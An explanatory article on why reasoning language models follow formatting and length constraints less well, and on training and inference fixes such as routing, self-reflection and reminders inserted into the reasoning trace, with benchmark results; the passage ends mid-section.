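# Training and inference fixes for instruction adherence in reasoning models

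## Reasoning models, constraints and how adherence is measured

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long working-out, called the *reasoning trace*, before it gives its final answer. In most such models, special markers open and close the trace so that an application can hide it and show the user only the answer. The model page for Microsoft's *MAI Thinking 1* describes the usual arrangement, in which the model produces an internal chain of thought before it responds, with more effort on harder prompts.

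The trace helps with mathematics, programming and other problems that take many steps. But users often also want the answer in a particular form, such as in fewer than 500 words, in Chinese or without commas. Reasoning models frequently fail to meet such requirements, and comparisons from 2025 found that training a model to reason, or merely prompting it to, usually made it worse at meeting them. Researchers have since proposed fixes that change either how a model is trained or how the finished model is run. A fix is useful if it restores much of the lost adherence (how often outputs satisfy the requirements in the prompt) without losing many correct answers. Both adherence and correctness take some care to measure.

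### Constraints and benchmarks

A constraint is an explicit requirement on the output. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) uses only constraints that a simple, deterministic program can verify. Such a program is called a *checker*. It can verify that a response has 450 to 500 words, but not that its tone is funny, since readers may disagree about what is funny. When a program can't verify a constraint, researchers use a second language model as the checker, and its mistakes affect the score.

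Programs that check adherence can also be wrong. If a prompt asks for an email that ends with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a plain string comparison fails because of the asterisks that mark the bold type. Zhou and colleagues therefore report a strict score and a loose one. The loose check tests eight versions of the response, which are the original and every combination of removing the first line, the last line and the font marks. It accepts the response if any version passes. This check accepts the bolded email, but it also accepts some answers that meet a word limit only after a line is removed.

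Their benchmark, IFEval, has 541 prompts with 25 types of constraint, and papers in this area report it more often than any other test. FollowBench includes constraints that a program cannot check. They concern content, situation, style, format and worked examples, and a strong language model grades the responses, as *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) explains. FollowBench's difficulty levels correspond to the number of constraints in each prompt, according to *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* (2025).

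*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024) introduced ComplexBench, which tests how models handle combined constraints. A prompt may impose several constraints at once, set tasks in sequence, make a requirement depend on a condition, or nest one of these structures inside another. The benchmark contains 1,150 instructions and uses both rules and a judging model to grade responses. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) note in *When Thinking Fails* that a response that fails one constraint is also scored as failing any constraints that depend on it, which affects how the results should be interpreted.

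By 2025, models with as few as two billion parameters scored above 80% on IFEval. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) argued that most models had overfitted to the benchmark's 25 constraint types. Their replacement, IFBench, has 300 prompts and 58 new constraints, such as a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. They attached these constraints to user requests they had withheld from public release, so that no model could have trained on the combination.

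MathIF also tests whether the model can still solve a hard problem, which the four benchmarks above do not. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) took 420 mathematics problems, from primary-school word problems to the American contest AIME, and added constraints on length, vocabulary, format, or the opening and closing words. A third of the prompts carry one constraint, a third two and a third three. Python programs check all the constraints, and a separate comparison with the known solution records whether the mathematics is right. All five benchmarks test the response to the user, while ReasonIF tests instructions about the reasoning trace itself.

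### The training methods

Two kinds of training turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. In *supervised fine-tuning*, the model learns to imitate example outputs, and each training step makes the example's tokens (words or pieces of words) a little more probable. The examples are often traces from a stronger reasoning model. The model picks up whatever habits they contain, so training on solved mathematics problems teaches it little about word limits.

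In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* the model produces its own outputs and an automatic check scores them, typically 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The scores then have to become changes to the model. An older method, PPO, trains a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to estimate how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) dispensed with that network and introduced GRPO, short for Group Relative Policy Optimization. GRPO samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares each one with the rest. If the $G$ outputs receive rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the *advantage* of output $i$ is

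$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

Training makes every token of an output more probable if the output's advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. GRPO also limits how much a single update can change the model and penalises drift from a reference copy.

If one of four outputs passes, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so the passing output has an advantage of about 1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. With pass-or-fail rewards, as in the version that *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes, every advantage is zero if all four outputs pass or all four fail, so the model learns nothing from a constraint it never satisfies. This is one reason to draw many samples per prompt (*DeepSeekMath* used 64), since, as *Reinforcement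 Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes, the advantage depends entirely on how an output compares with the others in its group.

The formula also shows how training on mathematics can fail to teach a model to follow constraints. If the check covers only the final number, a correct solution that breaks the word limit gets the same reward as one that keeps to it, so the reward does not train the model to stay within the limit.

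### Hard and soft accuracy

For a prompt with $n$ constraints, let $I_i$ be 1 if the output satisfies constraint $i$ and 0 if it does not. Fu and colleagues define

$$\text{hard accuracy} = \prod_{i=1}^{n} I_i, \qquad \text{soft accuracy} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I_i,$$

and average each over all prompts in the benchmark.

Suppose a prompt asks for a solution entirely in lowercase, without commas and in fewer than 500 words. The model writes 320 words in lowercase but uses a comma. Its hard accuracy on this prompt is 1 × 0 × 1 = 0 and its soft accuracy is 2/3. If it satisfies all three constraints on a second prompt, its average hard accuracy over the two prompts is 50% and its average soft accuracy is 83.3%.

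IFEval's prompt-level accuracy is the same as hard accuracy. Its instruction-level accuracy is close to soft accuracy, but it is the share of all constraints satisfied, pooled across prompts, so the two differ a little when some prompts have more constraints than others. The choice of measure can change a score considerably. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, the same GPT-4 responses scored 76.89% on strict prompt-level accuracy and 85.37% on loose instruction-level accuracy. Fu and colleagues report the strict prompt-level measure on IFEval, while Li and colleagues report the loose instruction-level one, so their scores are not directly comparable.

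### How much adherence reasoning costs

Fu and colleagues tested 23 reasoning models on MathIF. The best, Qwen3-14B, reached a hard accuracy of 50.71% (213 of 420 prompts). Model size predicted scores poorly. A 70-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 scored 41.43%, below Qwen3-4B at 44.05%. The difficulty of the mathematics mattered more. Qwen3-14B satisfied every constraint on 71.11% of the primary-school problems but on only 20.00% of the AIME problems.

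Qwen3-14B's hard accuracy fell from 63.57% with one constraint to 40.71% with two, then rose to 47.86% with three. The most likely reason for the rise is that the sampled pairs and triples contain different mixes of easy and hard constraints.

Showing that reasoning causes the low scores requires comparing the same model before and after it learned to reason. Fu and colleagues made this comparison with four small models from the Qwen2.5 family, starting from about 40,000 mathematics problems. For fine-tuning, they collected traces from QwQ-32B, a stronger reasoning model, and kept the roughly 18,000 that were correct and not too long. For reinforcement learning, they used GRPO with a reward for correct answers. The table below gives the results for Qwen2.5-7B in per cent, and its last column is the average over five mathematics benchmarks without added constraints.

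| Training | Hard accuracy | Soft accuracy | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 15.95 | 33.13 | 13.59 |
| Fine-tuning | 7.86 | 21.03 | 23.10 |
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 7.62 | 21.07 | 32.82 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 10.48 | 27.26 | 28.39 |
| Reinforcement learning only, with a format reward | 14.52 | 32.50 | 24.80 |

Fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning more than doubled the mathematics score but cut hard accuracy from 67 prompts to 32. Almost all of that drop occurred during fine-tuning.

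This is the most striking of the four cases, but its base model was never good at following instructions. The other three lost between one and two and a half points under the same treatment, or about ten prompts at most. Finished models give firmer evidence because they follow instructions better to begin with, which leaves more room for a drop. On IFEval, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct scored 90.38%, while the DeepSeek-R1 distillation built on it scored 78.74%. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct scored 80.96%, while s1-32B, a reasoning model made from it, scored 58.04%. Both reasoning models also scored lower than their originals on FollowBench.

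Reasoning can reduce instruction adherence without any further training. Li and colleagues prompted ordinary models to think step by step before answering, and 13 of 14 did worse on IFEval. Llama-3-8B-Instruct fell from 75.2% to 59.0%. Stronger models lost much less. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 90.6% without its built-in reasoning and 90.2% with it, a difference too small to support a firm conclusion.

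All of these figures date from 2025, and newer models do far better on IFBench, the nearest comparable test. When Pyatkin and colleagues published IFBench, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. In November 2026, Grok 4.3 led Artificial Analysis' public ranking, *IFBench Benchmark*, with 83.3%, followed by Grok 4.20 in reasoning mode and MiniMax-M3 with 82.9% each. Artificial Analysis (2026) had already dropped IFBench from its main index in June because the test no longer separated the best models.

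Reasoning models can now satisfy most unfamiliar constraints, though the top-ranked model still fails about one time in six. The IFBench ranking does not show whether reasoning still reduces adherence, because it compares models with one another and not with versions of themselves that answer directly. IFBench also attaches its constraints to everyday requests, whereas MathIF scores were lowest on contest mathematics.

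### Two explanations

The first explanation is that reasoning draws the model's attention away from the constraint. Attention is the mechanism through which a language model uses earlier text. For each new token, every layer of the network distributes weights over the tokens so far, and the weights add up to one. Li and colleagues measured how much of this weight lands on the constraint. They had GPT-4o pick out the words in each prompt that express a constraint, which gives a set $C$ of token positions. Let $a_j^{(l,t)}$ be the weight that layer $l$ gives to token $j$ when the model writes its $t$-th token, averaged over the layer's parallel attention heads. The *constraint attention* is then the average weight on a constraint token:

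$$\alpha^{(l,t)} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{j \in C} a_j^{(l,t)}.$$

They ran each model twice on every instruction, once going straight to the answer and once with reasoning first. In both runs they averaged $\alpha$ over the tokens of the answer only, and wrote the result as $\bar\beta$. The attention drop is the difference

$$\Delta\beta = \bar\beta_{\text{direct}} - \bar\beta_{\text{reasoning}}.$$

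The drop was positive in most cases. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on IFEval, the average drop was larger on prompts where reasoning had hurt adherence than on prompts where it had helped, especially in the early and middle layers. The idea fits the failures they read by hand, in which models that had reasoned would plan the content carefully and then exceed the word limit, or add a helpful English gloss to an answer that was supposed to be in another language.

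But a positive drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attention weights add up to one and any extra text dilutes them. If a model spread its attention evenly over 200 tokens, each would receive 0.005. With a trace of 1,800 more tokens, each would receive 0.0005, whatever the trace was about. The contrast between prompts where reasoning hurt and those where it helped is more informative, but it is still a correlation. Li and colleagues did not alter attention directly to test whether adherence changed, and they say only that the shift might explain part of the loss.

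Fu and colleagues favour the explanation that a longer trace puts more text between the constraint in the prompt and the final answer, which makes the constraint easier to lose. They sorted the outputs of three models into six groups by trace length and found that hard and soft accuracy both declined as traces grew. This comparison also has a confounder, since hard problems produce long traces and adherence is lower on hard problems anyway. Li and colleagues, however, found no meaningful correlation between reasoning length and adherence.

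The explanations are compatible, since distance may be one reason attention falls, but they suggest different remedies. If distance is the cause, shortening the trace or repeating the constraint just before the answer should help. If the cause is what the trace covers, a short trace spent entirely on content could be as harmful as a long one, and the remedy would be to skip reasoning on some prompts or to train the model to reason about the constraints.

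### Share restored and accuracy cost

Comparing such remedies requires a common scale. Let $A_0$ be adherence without reasoning, $A_r$ adherence with reasoning, and $A_f$ adherence with reasoning after the fix. Then

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{A_f - A_r}{A_0 - A_r}.$$

A value of 0% means that the fix recovered none of the adherence lost with reasoning, and 100% means that it recovered all of it. The "without reasoning" baseline is the model before it learned to reason for training fixes, and the same model answering directly for inference fixes.

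Let $M_r$ and $M_f$ be the percentage of correct answers on reasoning tasks before and after the fix. Then

$$\text{accuracy cost} = M_r - M_f,$$

in percentage points. The tasks must be identical in both measurements, because constraints lower correctness by themselves. Qwen3-14B solved 71.43% of the MathIF problems in their plain form and 64.29% with constraints attached, and no fix was involved.

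The last two rows of the table above give an example. Fu and colleagues tried a variant of reinforcement learning that added a small reward, 0.1, when the output contained the special reasoning markers. Reinforcement learning without this bonus had lowered hard accuracy from 15.95% to 10.48%. With the bonus, hard accuracy was 14.52%, which recovered 4.04 of the 5.47 points lost, or about 74%. However, average mathematics accuracy was 3.59 points lower with the bonus, at 24.80% compared with 28.39% without it.

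The 74% is uncertain because it represents 17 prompts regained out of 23 lost, and another round of sampling could shift it noticeably. The ratio becomes useless when the original loss is tiny. For example, the smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B lost two prompts after reinforcement learning and gained six with the format reward, so its restored share is 300%. The format reward had almost no effect on the two mathematics-specialised models.

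Many papers on adherence report only instruction benchmarks, from which one can compute the share restored but not the accuracy lost. This omission is serious because simply undoing the training gives a perfect share restored. For example, reverting Qwen2.5-7B to its base model after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning restores exactly 100%, but loses 32.82 − 13.59 = 19.23 points of accuracy, which is everything the model had gained in mathematics.

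An instruction benchmark would not show that loss, because its prompts seldom need long reasoning. One IFEval prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in less than 487 words. A model that has stopped reasoning, or reasons badly, can still pass the check. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they tested their remedies only on instruction-following tasks, so it is unknown how much the remedies reduce accuracy, if at all. The reduction could possibly be large enough to cancel the whole benefit of reasoning.

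## Reasoning only when it helps

If reasoning leads a model to break constraints on some prompts and helps it satisfy them on others, a system could decide for each prompt whether to reason. Li and colleagues tried two ways of making that decision and two remedies that keep the reasoning but try to correct its effects. They evaluated more than 20 models in the version published at NeurIPS, but the scores below come from the preprint, whose results table lists 13.

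### Where reasoning helps and where it hurts

Before designing the remedies, Li and colleagues read all 541 IFEval samples and more than 1,000 from ComplexBench to find cases where reasoning changed whether a constraint was satisfied. Reasoning tended to help with structure, such as producing valid JSON or putting the whole answer in quotation marks, and with unusual requirements about words and characters, such as using the letter q six times or exactly 15 capitalised words. One prompt asked for a cover letter that ended with a given phone number, with nothing after it. Without reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet added a full stop after the number and failed. With reasoning, its trace included the requirement that the number be the last text, and it left the full stop out.

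Reasoning did harm mostly when the model neglected mechanical rules or added things nobody had requested. In one case, the model had to repeat the request and then write a hotel advertisement without using commas. With reasoning, it repeated one more sentence of the request than it did without reasoning, and that sentence contained a comma.

Another example from Li and colleagues casts some doubt on their scoring. The task was to write a haiku in Italian with no commas and at least four n's. Claude's haiku, written after reasoning, met every requirement, but they count it as a failure because the reasoning trace contained commas, even though they say elsewhere that they scored only the answer. If traces affected the scores on other prompts too, part of the measured loss came from text that an application would normally hide, and any remedy that removed the trace would appear to fix that part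 of the loss.

### The four remedies

Li and colleagues first tried adding corrected examples to the prompt. They took outputs in which reasoning had led to a failure, rewrote them by hand to satisfy every constraint, and placed the reasoning and answer for each before the new instruction. Because the examples were long, the prompt had room for only four on IFEval and three on ComplexBench.

In *self-reflection*, the model reasons and answers as usual, then receives its reasoning trace and answer in a second prompt. It must state whether the answer satisfies every constraint, then either repeat the answer or revise it. This takes two passes per original prompt.

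In *self-selective reasoning*, the model reads the instruction and replies only yes or no to whether reasoning would help it satisfy the constraints. Based on that reply, it then reasons or answers directly. In *classifier-selective reasoning*, a separate trained model makes this decision.

The table shows IFEval scores in per cent, using the loose instruction-level measure.

| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Examples | Reflection | Own choice | Classifier |
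|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 86.9 | 79.5 | 80.2 | 81.7 | 80.8 | 85.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86.5 | 79.5 | 87.4 | 87.6 | 81.9 | 84.8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.6 | 90.2 | 89.3 | 92.1 | 90.4 | 90.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 85.2 | 84.3 | 85.2 | 88.3 | 85.3 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 49.0 | 40.7 | 13.1 | 34.9 | 45.7 | 47.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 70.4 | 61.9 | 37.2 | 64.9 | 61.9 | 68.8 |
| Llama-3-8B | 75.2 | 59.0 | 36.8 | 65.1 | 59.0 | 69.7 |
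| Llama-3.1-70B | 85.6 | 77.3 | 44.5 | 84.3 | 77.3 | 83.2 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 53.0 | 56.4 | 32.0 | 55.6 | 33.1 | 55.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35.9 | 31.6 | 20.1 | 26.6 | 32.7 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 63.6 | 57.7 | 63.4 | 74.3 | 59.7 | 68.8 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 16.8 | 13.7 | 22.0 | 20.0 | 13.9 | 17.0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.9 | 25.1 | 30.1 | 36.4 | 26.2 | 30.1 |

Corrected examples had the most erratic effect. They raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by eight points, to slightly above its direct score, but cut Llama-3.1-70B's from 77.3% to 44.5%. Li and colleagues point to the small number of examples and the limited set of models they came from. A shortage of examples can't explain Llama's drop, since it did far better with none. The examples themselves must have done harm, perhaps because the model imitated their content or layout.

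Self-reflection worked best on IFEval, where it was the most effective of the four remedies for seven models, including both Claude Sonnets, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-70B. But it lowered the scores of the weakest models, by almost six points for Llama-3.2-1B and five for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Li and colleagues suspect that such small models are bad at evaluating their own answers.

On ComplexBench, reflection lowered the scores of 10 out of 14 models, by the paper's count. DeepSeek-V3 fell from 71.1% to 65.2%, even though reflection had raised its IFEval score by four points, so model weakness does not fully explain the drops. Nested and conditional requirements are probably harder to check, and when a model wrongly decides that a good answer fails them, it rewrites that answer.

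Li and colleagues applied reflection only to answers written after reasoning, so their study also lacks a control that applies it to direct answers. Direct answers might do just as well with the same check, in which case the gain comes from the check.

The models were not good at deciding for themselves when to reason. Li and colleagues compared each decision with the results with and without reasoning, and found high recall but low precision. The models chose to reason on most of the prompts where reasoning helped, but also on many where it didn't. High recall is little evidence of judgement, since a model that always chooses to reason has perfect recall. Three of the Llama models scored exactly the same on IFEval as they had when reasoning on every prompt, which is what one would expect if they always chose to reason.

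Mixtral scored 53.0% when answering directly and 56.4% with reasoning, but only 33.1% when it chose whether to reason. Choosing at random would on average have scored between the first two figures, so either its choices were systematically wrong or something else in the procedure failed.

Self-selection worked better on ComplexBench, where it improved every model. Llama-3.1-70B rose from 60.2% to 66.7%, but its direct score was 66.8%. Most of the other models also finished within a point of their direct scores.

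### How the classifier works

To build the classifier, Li and colleagues ran the target model twice on every instruction, once without reasoning and once with it, and scored both answers. They labelled an instruction 1 if the reasoned answer satisfied more constraints and 0 otherwise, including ties. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on half of the labelled instructions for three epochs (passes through the data) to predict the label from the instruction alone. On the other half, they used its predictions to decide whether the target model should reason.

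Each target model needs its own classifier, because reasoning may help one model follow an instruction but hinder another. Supporting a new model therefore requires new paired runs and training another classifier. The classifier is also several times larger than the smallest target models.

For Llama-3-8B, the classifier recovered about two thirds of the adherence that reasoning had cost:

$$\text{share restored} = \frac{69.7 - 59.0}{75.2 - 59.0} = \frac{10.7}{16.2} \approx 66\%.$$

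By the same calculation, it restored 71% for Llama-3.1-70B and 85% for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The figure for Qwen2.5-7B is 188%, because choosing between the modes with the classifier scored higher than using either mode alone. It restored nothing for DeepSeek-V3, which had lost less than a point.

Li and colleagues report validation accuracy between 0.75 and 0.92 for most classifiers. That range is hard to interpret without knowing how often reasoning helps. If reasoning gives a better answer on 10% of prompts, a classifier that never chooses reasoning is right 90% of the time.

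The validation set was also small, at a tenth of the training half, or about 27 prompts for IFEval. They chose the classifier's base model, learning rate and number of epochs by searching a grid of 160 combinations for the best validation accuracy. The best of so many scores on so few prompts tends to overstate the classifier's accuracy.

### Compared with never reasoning

Li and colleagues compared each remedy with always reasoning. The other obvious baseline is never reasoning, which by definition restores all of the lost adherence and needs no classifier. On IFEval, the classifier scored below this baseline for all but 3 of the 13 models (Qwen2.5-7B, Mixtral and the smaller R1 distillation). The 13 models averaged 63.8% without reasoning, 58.2% with reasoning and 63.1% with the classifier.

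On ComplexBench, the classifier and the direct answers scored almost the same. Among 11 of the models, the classifier was ahead for four, tied for one and behind for six, and no gap exceeded one point. Its best result was for Llama-3.1-70B, where it scored 67.8% and direct answers scored 66.8%.

Differences this small may not mean much in either direction. Only the classifier needed a held-out half of the data, but the table compares every remedy with the same two scores, one for direct answers and one for reasoning. If those scores cover all the prompts, a gap of a point or two on IFEval could come from how the prompts were split.

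Li and colleagues recommend self-reflection or the classifier for simple instructions, and either selective method for complex ones. Their results support reflection in some cases, since it beat the direct answer for 7 of the 13 models on IFEval. The results give little reason to prefer the classifier to switching reasoning off, at least on prompts that test only constraints.

Switching reasoning off is a poor default for some models, however. Zhao, Sui and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Large Reasoning Models*, made dedicated reasoning models answer directly by placing the marker that ends the reasoning trace immediately after the user's input. QwQ-32B, which learned to reason through large-scale reinforcement learning, fell from 75.60% to 64.51% on IFEval and from 72.94% to 48.24% on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. The 70-billion-parameter R1 distillation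 lost 12 points on IFEval and 30 on MMLU-Pro.

Unlike the other models, s1.1-32B improved by about five points on both tests when it skipped its trace, though it started very low, at 37.34% on IFEval. The large losses in other models probably occurred because those models have had little practice at answering without a trace. Li and colleagues' models were mostly trained to answer directly, so their direct scores are a much stronger baseline.

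### The most a perfect router could gain

A *router* is anything that sends each prompt to one mode or the other, such as Li and colleagues' classifier. How much it can gain depends on how often the two modes disagree. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) measured this disagreement on IFEval, using five Qwen3 models with a built-in reasoning switch. Each model had the same weights and task text in both modes, and the reasoning trace was removed before scoring so that commas in it could not count as failures.

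Under these conditions, reasoning lowered hard accuracy by 0.55 to 3.52 points, much less than in most of Li and colleagues' comparisons. Yet turning reasoning on or off changed the outcome for 10 to 20% of prompts. All figures in the table are percentages of the 541 prompts, and the last column can be calculated from the others.

| Model | Direct | Reasoning | Passed only with reasoning | Passed only directly | Perfect router |
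|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 62.48 | 58.96 | 8.3 | 11.8 | 70.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 73.01 | 70.61 | 5.5 | 7.9 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.05 | 73.75 | 5.2 | 6.5 | 80.3 |
| Qwen3-14B | 76.52 | 75.97 | 4.8 | 5.4 | 81.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 76.16 | 73.94 | 4.6 | 6.8 | 80.8 |

To see how the last column is calculated, suppose a model passes 70 of 100 prompts in both modes, 5 only with reasoning and 8 only directly, and fails the other 17. It scores 78% directly and 75% with reasoning. A router that always chose the right mode would score 70 + 5 + 8 = 83%. This ceiling is the direct score plus the share of prompts that pass only with reasoning.

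For the Qwen3 models, this puts the highest possible score 4.6 to 8.3 points above the score from never reasoning. Reasoning on every prompt can therefore lower the average score slightly even when reasoning selectively could raise it by more. That gain is hard to achieve, because with Qwen3-14B the router would have to find the roughly 26 prompts out of 541 where reasoning helps.

Mistakes in choosing when to reason quickly cancel the gain. Suppose that in the example above a router sends four of the five prompts that need reasoning to the reasoning mode, along with half of the eight that need a direct answer. It gains four prompts and loses four, so it scores 78%, the same as never reasoning. Low precision also cancels the gain for models that decide for themselves when to reason.

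The ceiling also somewhat overstates what a classifier could achieve, because two attempts at the same prompt can differ by chance. Taking the better of two direct answers would also outscore a single one, and no classifier could predict these chance differences from the instruction. Senthil Kumar repeated the Qwen3 runs with two other random seeds and found the same direction for every model, but results on individual prompts could still flip between runs while the average stays stable.

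Many of the flips follow a pattern. Senthil Kumar sorted IFEval's 25 constraint types by how reasoning affected them. Five types improved, all of which require counting or coordinating something across the whole answer, such as the number of words or how often a letter appears. Nine types got worse. These require an exact form that a single slip would break, such as no commas, all lowercase, a fixed ending or a required language. The other 11 showed no stable direction. Across the Qwen3 models, reasoning raised the pass rate by 5.3 points for counting constraints and lowered it by 8.5 points for exact-form ones.

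Senthil Kumar sorted the instructions into groups after seeing the Qwen3 results, so the split in Qwen3 is partly a product of the sorting. Tencent's Hunyuan models provide a fairer test because the groups were kept fixed. In the four Hunyuan models, reasoning improved the counting group by 10.6 to 20.1 points and worsened the exact-form group by 5.3 to 9.6. Overall, reasoning slightly improved instruction following in three of the models and left the fourth unchanged. Even with no average loss to recover, a router that always chose correctly between reasoning and answering directly would have beaten direct answers alone by 10 to 13 points.

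A router could therefore start with a simple rule that turns reasoning on when a prompt requires counting and off when it requires an exact form. This rule would not require paired runs for each model, but it doesn't cover prompts that require both, such as exactly 300 words and no commas.

Senthil Kumar's results also conflict in places with the cases Li and colleagues collected. Both studies found that reasoning helps with letter counts and hurts with commas, lowercase text, foreign-language answers and verbatim repetition. But Senthil Kumar found that reasoning helps with word limits and hurts with quotation marks around an answer, while Li and colleagues reported the opposite for both. Li and colleagues picked out recurring patterns by hand, so Senthil Kumar's averages are better evidence of how often reasoning hurts adherence to each constraint. Prompted and built-in reasoning may also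 have different effects.

Some of the exact-form penalty comes from length. Reasoning made some final answers longer, which left more places for a stray comma. When Senthil Kumar compared only pairs of answers with similar word counts, the penalty fell from 8.5 points to between 1.6 and 2.3. Keeping the final answer short might recover part of the loss without any routing. The estimate is rough because matching discarded between 42% and 76% of the pairs, including those in which reasoning had changed the length most.

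The traces usually did mention the constraint. Senthil Kumar used a model built for ranking search results to score how closely each passage of a trace matched the constraint, and the closest match most often came in the first third of the trace. But a closer match hardly predicted success. The correlation with passing was about 0.02 for counting constraints and about −0.05 for exact-form constraints. A different measure of similarity gave a positive correlation for the exact-form group, so only the result for counting is reasonably secure. On counting constraints, the reasoning model often wrote about the rule and then failed to follow it.

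Another experiment suggests that part of the damage occurs before the trace begins. Senthil Kumar took cases in which one mode passed and the other failed, recorded the model's internal activations as it read the prompt in the successful mode, and inserted them into the failing run one component at a time. The model then rewrote its whole response. On average, this repaired 32 to 58% of the exact-form failures, depending on model size, but only 14 to 40% of the counting failures.

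This fits the idea that counting benefits from work done in the reasoning trace, while exact form depends more on how the model has processed the prompt. But the two groups are not strictly comparable, because the exact-form repairs moved activations from direct mode into reasoning mode and the counting repairs moved them from reasoning mode into direct mode. Inserting direct-mode activations may also have made the model reason less.

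### Hard problems that carry constraints

A router is useful mainly because some prompts need reasoning for their content. Neither Senthil Kumar nor Li and colleagues measured accuracy on mathematics or code. A router that answers a request for a comma-free email directly but reasons through a contest problem could preserve accuracy that would be lost by never reasoning. Whether a router achieves this depends on what it learned to predict.

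Li and colleagues' labels depend only on whether a response satisfies the constraints, not on whether its answer is correct. Suppose a contest problem comes with the instruction to use no commas. Answering directly, the model avoids commas but gets the wrong number. When it reasons first, it gets the right number but uses one comma. The label is 0, so the classifier learns to skip reasoning on such problems, which improves adherence but loses correct answers. A mathematics problem with no constraints would also be labelled 0, because the labelling rule marks ties as 0.

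Labels that also counted correctness would avoid the worst of this, but they would not help in the example, because neither mode produced an answer that was both correct and free of commas, and a router can only choose between answers the model can give.

In *HRBench*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how routing affects accuracy on mathematics, science and programming problems without added constraints. In their simplest version, the model judges how hard each problem is and then picks the mode. Four of six models did better this way than when they always reasoned. Qwen3.5-9B, for example, rose from 40.9% to 44.1%. The other two did much worse. Seed-OSS-36B fell from 51.5% to 39.2%, and gpt-oss-20B fell from 36.4% to 29.2%.

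Routing lowered accuracy most in these two models, which also depended most on reasoning. Seed-OSS-36B solved only 27.0% of the problems with reasoning off, so it was likely to fail any hard problem wrongly routed to that mode. Qwen3.5-9B solved 42.4% with reasoning off, slightly more than with it always on, so a routing error could do little harm.

Developers can also train the model to choose its own mode, which removes the need for a separate classifier. *AdaptThink* (2025) reports that this cut the average response length of a 7-billion-parameter model by 40.1% on three mathematics benchmarks while raising accuracy by 2.3%. The method in *Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) skips reasoning on up to 77.6% of the problems in MATH-500, a relatively easy set, and reasons more often on AIME problems. *When2Think* (2026) warns that such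 reductions can lower accuracy when hard problems receive too little reasoning.

These results concern correct answers and length, and the models learned to decide whether to reason based on the difficulty of the problem. Difficulty is a poor guide to whether reasoning will help a model follow constraints. Writing an email of exactly 300 words is easy, so such a model would probably answer directly, even though reasoning helps with counting. It would reason at length about a hard problem whose answer must not contain commas, although reasoning makes models worse at following exact-form constraints.

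*Inverse IFEval* (2025) does test adherence in a model that can choose whether to reason, Doubao-Seed-1.6-thinking, which can also be set to reason always or never. The test's instructions go against conventions that models pick up in training. Doubao did best when it always reasoned and worst overall when it never did, and Qwen3 models also did better with reasoning on. On the Chinese version of the test, however, Doubao did worse when it chose whether to reason than when it never reasoned.

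## Putting the instructions back into the reasoning

A router cannot help with a prompt that the model fails both with and without reasoning. Another option is to let the model reason and insert the constraint into its trace. A language model continues whatever text it has so far, so the program running the model can add a sentence to the trace, and the model will continue as if it had written the sentence itself.

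In 2025, two groups tried adding instructions back at opposite ends of the reasoning trace. One placed a reminder at the start, which raised adherence with little apparent downside. The other repeated the constraint at the end, which in the best case raised adherence by much more but also led to more wrong answers. The groups used different tasks and measures, so the contrast alone does not show that early reminders are safer.

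### A reminder at the start

In *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention*, Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025) used a second model, GPT-4o, to help write the reminders. GPT-4o read the user's prompt, picked out every hard constraint and produced a sentence such as "Ensure the answer does not use any commas." A short program then added "I should" to the front.

To decide when to insert this sentence, they used a list of *trigger strings*. Let $r_{<i}$ be the trace before its $i$-th token, $v$ the reminder and $S$ the set of triggers. Before the model writes each token, a monitor applies the rule

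$$\text{intervene}(r_{<i}) = \begin{cases} [r_{<i}, v] & \text{if } r_{<i} \text{ ends with a string in } S,\\ \text{no change} & \text{otherwise,}\end{cases}$$

where $[r_{<i}, v]$ is the trace with the reminder attached to its end.

If the only trigger is the marker that opens the trace, the monitor adds the reminder right after the marker, before the model generates its next token. The trace then no longer ends with the marker, so the monitor does nothing more and the model reasons as usual. With "wait" or "Hmm" as triggers, the reminder would arrive in the middle of the reasoning, and with the closing marker, just before the answer. Wu and colleagues tried all three positions, found the start most effective, and used it for their main experiments.

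The method leaves the model's weights alone and adds only a sentence to each trace, plus the call to GPT-4o.

### How much adherence it adds

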